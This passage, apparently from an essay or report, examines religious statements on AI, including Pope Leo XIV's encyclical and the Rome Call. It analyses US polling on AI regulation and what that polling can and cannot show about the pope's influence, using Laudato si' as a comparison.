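The Church's record also raises doubts about whether it should advise others on oversight. In *The Catholic Church has had its own governance failures*, Hurley (2026) considers this a fair question because the Church responded so slowly to child sexual abuse by clergy. Pope John Paul II first formally addressed the crisis in 1993, eight years after a report identified the problem as widespread. Hurley replies that Pope Leo understands these failures and thanks journalists in the encyclical for helping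 the Church reform.

Hurley's reply supports a stronger argument for independent oversight than the Church could make if it had no failures of its own. Church leaders had moral teaching and internal authority, but outsiders still had to expose what had gone wrong. An AI company that relies on its own ethics team could fail in a similar way.

### Other Christian and interfaith statements

In 2023, delegates to the annual meeting of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution calling on leaders in government and industry to develop, regulate and use AI with great care. The resolution expresses the delegates' view but does not bind local churches, which govern themselves. Barna also found that pastors are more worried about AI than practicing Christians in general, so leaders' statements may not reflect members' views.

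Some religious leaders want faster progress on certain kinds of AI and limits on others. In May 2025 the evangelical pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote an open letter to President Trump that favored rapid development of AI tools that could cure diseases, but opposed building autonomous machines smarter than humans that nobody knows how to control. A survey that asked only whether AI should develop faster or slower would not capture this position.

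The best-known agreement between religious leaders and AI companies is the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, launched it in 2020. Microsoft and IBM were among the first signatories, endorsing principles such as transparency, impartiality and responsibility. Jewish and Muslim representatives signed in 2023, and Buddhist, Hindu and other religious representatives signed at Hiroshima in 2024.

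A common objection to consultations between companies and religious thinkers is that some traditions get more influence than others, as the order of these signatures illustrates. The later signatories endorsed principles that a Catholic institution had already launched with technology companies. They may have fully agreed with the principles, but they had less influence over what those principles covered. Companies can also consult traditions with large central institutions more easily than those with many independent teachers. A company that wants advice on how its chatbot should discuss caste, for instance, would get different answers depending on which Hindus it asked.

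The Rome Call is voluntary. A company can sign it without letting anyone inspect its models, so a signature is better evidence of shared language than of oversight. Companies may benefit from associating with religious leaders even if they change little. It would be more informative to know whether a consultation led a company to alter or cancel a product.

### How people received the encyclical

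*Magnifica Humanitas* drew attention well beyond the Church. The Associated Press' *‘Love My Woke Pope’* (2026) describes a video that an Instagram meme account with more than 3 million followers posted about Pope Leo's call to "disarm" AI. The caption read, "Love my woke pope (I'm not even Catholic)". Another viral post joked about "the atheism leaving my body" when the pope criticized AI.

In these posts, as in the ones Singler collected about being "blessed by the algorithm", users may adopt religious language without adopting a belief. The posts show that some nonreligious people enjoyed the pope's message, but many of them may have disliked AI already, and sharing a joke is much easier than contacting a legislator.

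Responses within the Trump administration were mixed. According to Beecher Local, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum essentially dismissed the pope's warnings as "editorializing". President Trump favors deregulation and has feuded publicly with Leo, so an official who praised the encyclical risked appearing to side with the pope against the president.

Congress may have been more receptive to the pope's views on AI. The National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill* cites a University of Pennsylvania study in which 65% of Americans said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. But one person the newspaper interviewed said there was still no federal legislation, despite bipartisan support. If public support has not been enough to produce a law, the pope might have more effect by influencing a few legislators than by persuading more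 voters.

### Support before the encyclical

Polls taken around the time of the encyclical could easily make it look more influential than it was. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, Fox News, 2026) reports a survey of 1,002 registered voters, 77% of whom said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Asked to choose a priority for regulation, 80% picked protecting the public interest and 19% picked promoting innovation.

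The encyclical cannot explain these results, because interviewers questioned the voters from May 15 to 18, before Leo released it. Fox News published the results on May 28, three days after the encyclical, with a video about the pope's warnings.

Toscano and Stone found similar support earlier, when they surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for a report the Institute for Family Studies published in January 2026. About 80% of respondents nationally wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harms to children, and 62% of voters thought states should be free to regulate AI. The institute had publicly opposed blocking state regulation, but it said it tried to word the questions neutrally, and some respondents complained that the survey favored the AI industry.

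Seventy percent of voters surveyed would hold a company liable if its AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 43% would if it gave a student incorrect study help. Many Americans seem to share the Vatican's view that companies should answer for what their systems do, at least when the harm is serious. The survey does not show that they hold this view for religious reasons. Among parents, 38% worried about AI's effect on their children's job prospects, and 26% worried about passing on religious practice.

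### Agreement with the pope's words

Two surveys tested whether people agreed with Leo's words without knowing they were his. Toscano and Stone removed the speakers' names from several quotations about AI. YouGov (2026) did the same with five lightly edited statements in a poll for The Economist from May 29 to June 1, days after the encyclical appeared.

| Speaker | Main idea | Survey | Share who agreed |
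|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI does not know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean | YouGov | 83% |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | AI will open up new ways of doing things | YouGov | 65% |
| Pope Leo XIV | People can embrace AI to relieve suffering if they keep their capacity for love | YouGov | 61% |
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment | Toscano and Stone | 60% |
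| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI will change jobs as earlier technologies did | YouGov | 54% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against working people and empowers an elite | Toscano and Stone | 44% |
| Marc Andreessen, investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | Toscano and Stone | 32% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | If anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die | YouGov | 22% |

Leo's three statements were well received in both surveys, but he doesn't call for a law in any of them. Someone who opposes all regulation could agree that AI doesn't understand love, or that engineers should have good morals. The statement about moral discernment may even appeal to people who would rather rely on developers' consciences than on inspectors.

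Americans with favorable and unfavorable views of the pope agreed with his statements about AI at similar rates. YouGov takes this as a sign that these ideas are less polarizing than other aspects of his papacy. The result is also weak evidence against a large, immediate effect of the encyclical, because if it had mainly persuaded his admirers, they should have agreed with the statements more than his critics did. However, agreement with one statement was already so high that the encyclical could have raised it only slightly.

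Hiding Pope Leo's name makes it easier to measure what people think of his ideas, but it removes the influence of his authority. Researchers could measure that influence by attributing the same call for safety tests to him for a random half of participants, leaving it anonymous for the rest, and then asking everyone about their support for a specific bill. If the pope's name raised support only among his admirers, an average across all participants could hide the effect.

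### Looking for a change in opinion

YouGov also provides the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. In its poll of May 9 to 11, 71% of Americans said AI was advancing too fast, compared with 65% in the poll that ended on June 1. If the encyclical had alarmed people, one would expect the figure to rise, but the two questions were similar rather than identical, so the wording could account for the drop.

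The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) could provide a better comparison. The center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, asking many of the same questions both times. Its tables break down the answers by party, age and use of AI, but not by religion. Without comparing Catholics with others, it is hard to separate the pope's influence from that of other events between March and June.

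Even with that comparison, the survey could detect only a large effect. If a fifth of respondents were Catholic, each wave would include about 265 of them. Their support for regulation would have to change by at least about 8 percentage points to stand out from chance. The effect would be even harder to detect in national totals. If Leo persuaded one in ten Catholics and nobody else, national support would rise by only 2 points, less than the Fox News poll's margin of error.

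Comparing Catholics with other Americans has a further problem, because many non-Catholics also heard the pope's message. If it persuaded both groups equally, researchers would find no difference between them and might wrongly conclude that it had persuaded nobody.

None of these results shows how support for regulation differs among Catholics, Protestants, members of other faiths and nonreligious people. The closest figure is from a Fox News poll taken before the encyclical, in which 52% of Catholic voters had a favorable view of AI itself, compared with 43% of all voters.

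Catholics' favorable view of AI does not imply that they were less supportive of regulation. A similar share of Republicans, 53%, viewed AI favorably, yet 77% of Republicans in Balara's report put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. Voters in households earning at least $100,000 also viewed AI favorably, so differences in income or party could explain some of the gap in favorability between Catholics and other voters.

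### The pope's influence and its limits

Leo is popular among American Catholics, which gives him some chance of persuading them. Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (2026) found that 78% had a favorable view of him, down from 84% in the summer of 2025. The newer survey began the day after the encyclical's release, but the decline cannot be attributed to the encyclical because the earlier survey took place many months before it. Religion News Service's *Pope Leo is very popular, though partisan polarization is growing, survey finds* (2026) reports that 12% viewed him unfavorably and 9% had never heard of him.

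In the wider population, 73% of Democrats view Leo favorably, compared with 47% of Republicans, according to PRRI's *Competing Visions of America at 250*. A message attributed to him may therefore appeal more to Democrats, even though the statements YouGov tested without naming him did not divide his admirers and critics.

Churches could also affect policy without changing anyone's opinion of AI. Toscano and Stone randomly varied the party and policies of a hypothetical congressional candidate and found that both Trump and Harris voters responded well to candidates who would make AI companies liable for harming children. The researchers caution that people are unreliable judges of how they would vote. Still, if a church told its members where candidates stood on liability, it might influence the votes of some who already wanted stricter rules.

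### The climate encyclical as a precedent

Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment, *Laudato si'*, is the closest precedent, and researchers disagree about its effect. *The Francis Effect* (Maibach et al., 2015) found that Americans were more worried about global warming that autumn than in the spring. The increase was larger among Catholics, and some respondents said the pope had influenced their views. But people may not know what changed their minds, and climate change was also in the news for other reasons that year.

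Li and colleagues (2016), however, found in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* that people who had heard of the encyclical were more divided along political lines over climate change than people who had not. Conservative Catholics who knew about it also tended to rate the pope as less credible on the subject. The researchers suggested that these Catholics faced a conflict between their Church and their political allies, and resolved it by discounting the pope.

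The two findings are compatible, since average concern can rise while the political gap widens. The second finding is only a correlation. People who follow politics closely are more likely both to hear about an encyclical and to hold firmly partisan views, so the polarization may predate the encyclical.

An experiment provides better evidence that a pope can have some effect. Schuldt and colleagues (2017) found that briefly showing Americans a picture of Pope Francis made them more likely to see climate change as a moral issue. But people can see something as a moral issue without supporting a law about it, and the effect of a picture may not last.

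AI regulation divides Americans less by party than climate policy does, so a conservative Catholic who agrees with Leo has less reason to feel disloyal to political allies. This could change if the dispute between Leo and Trump makes AI regulation a test of loyalty. A papal appeal for an international treaty would be more likely to divide Catholics by party than an appeal to hold companies responsible for harm to children. In the Fox News poll, large majorities of both parties put protecting the public first, but six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.
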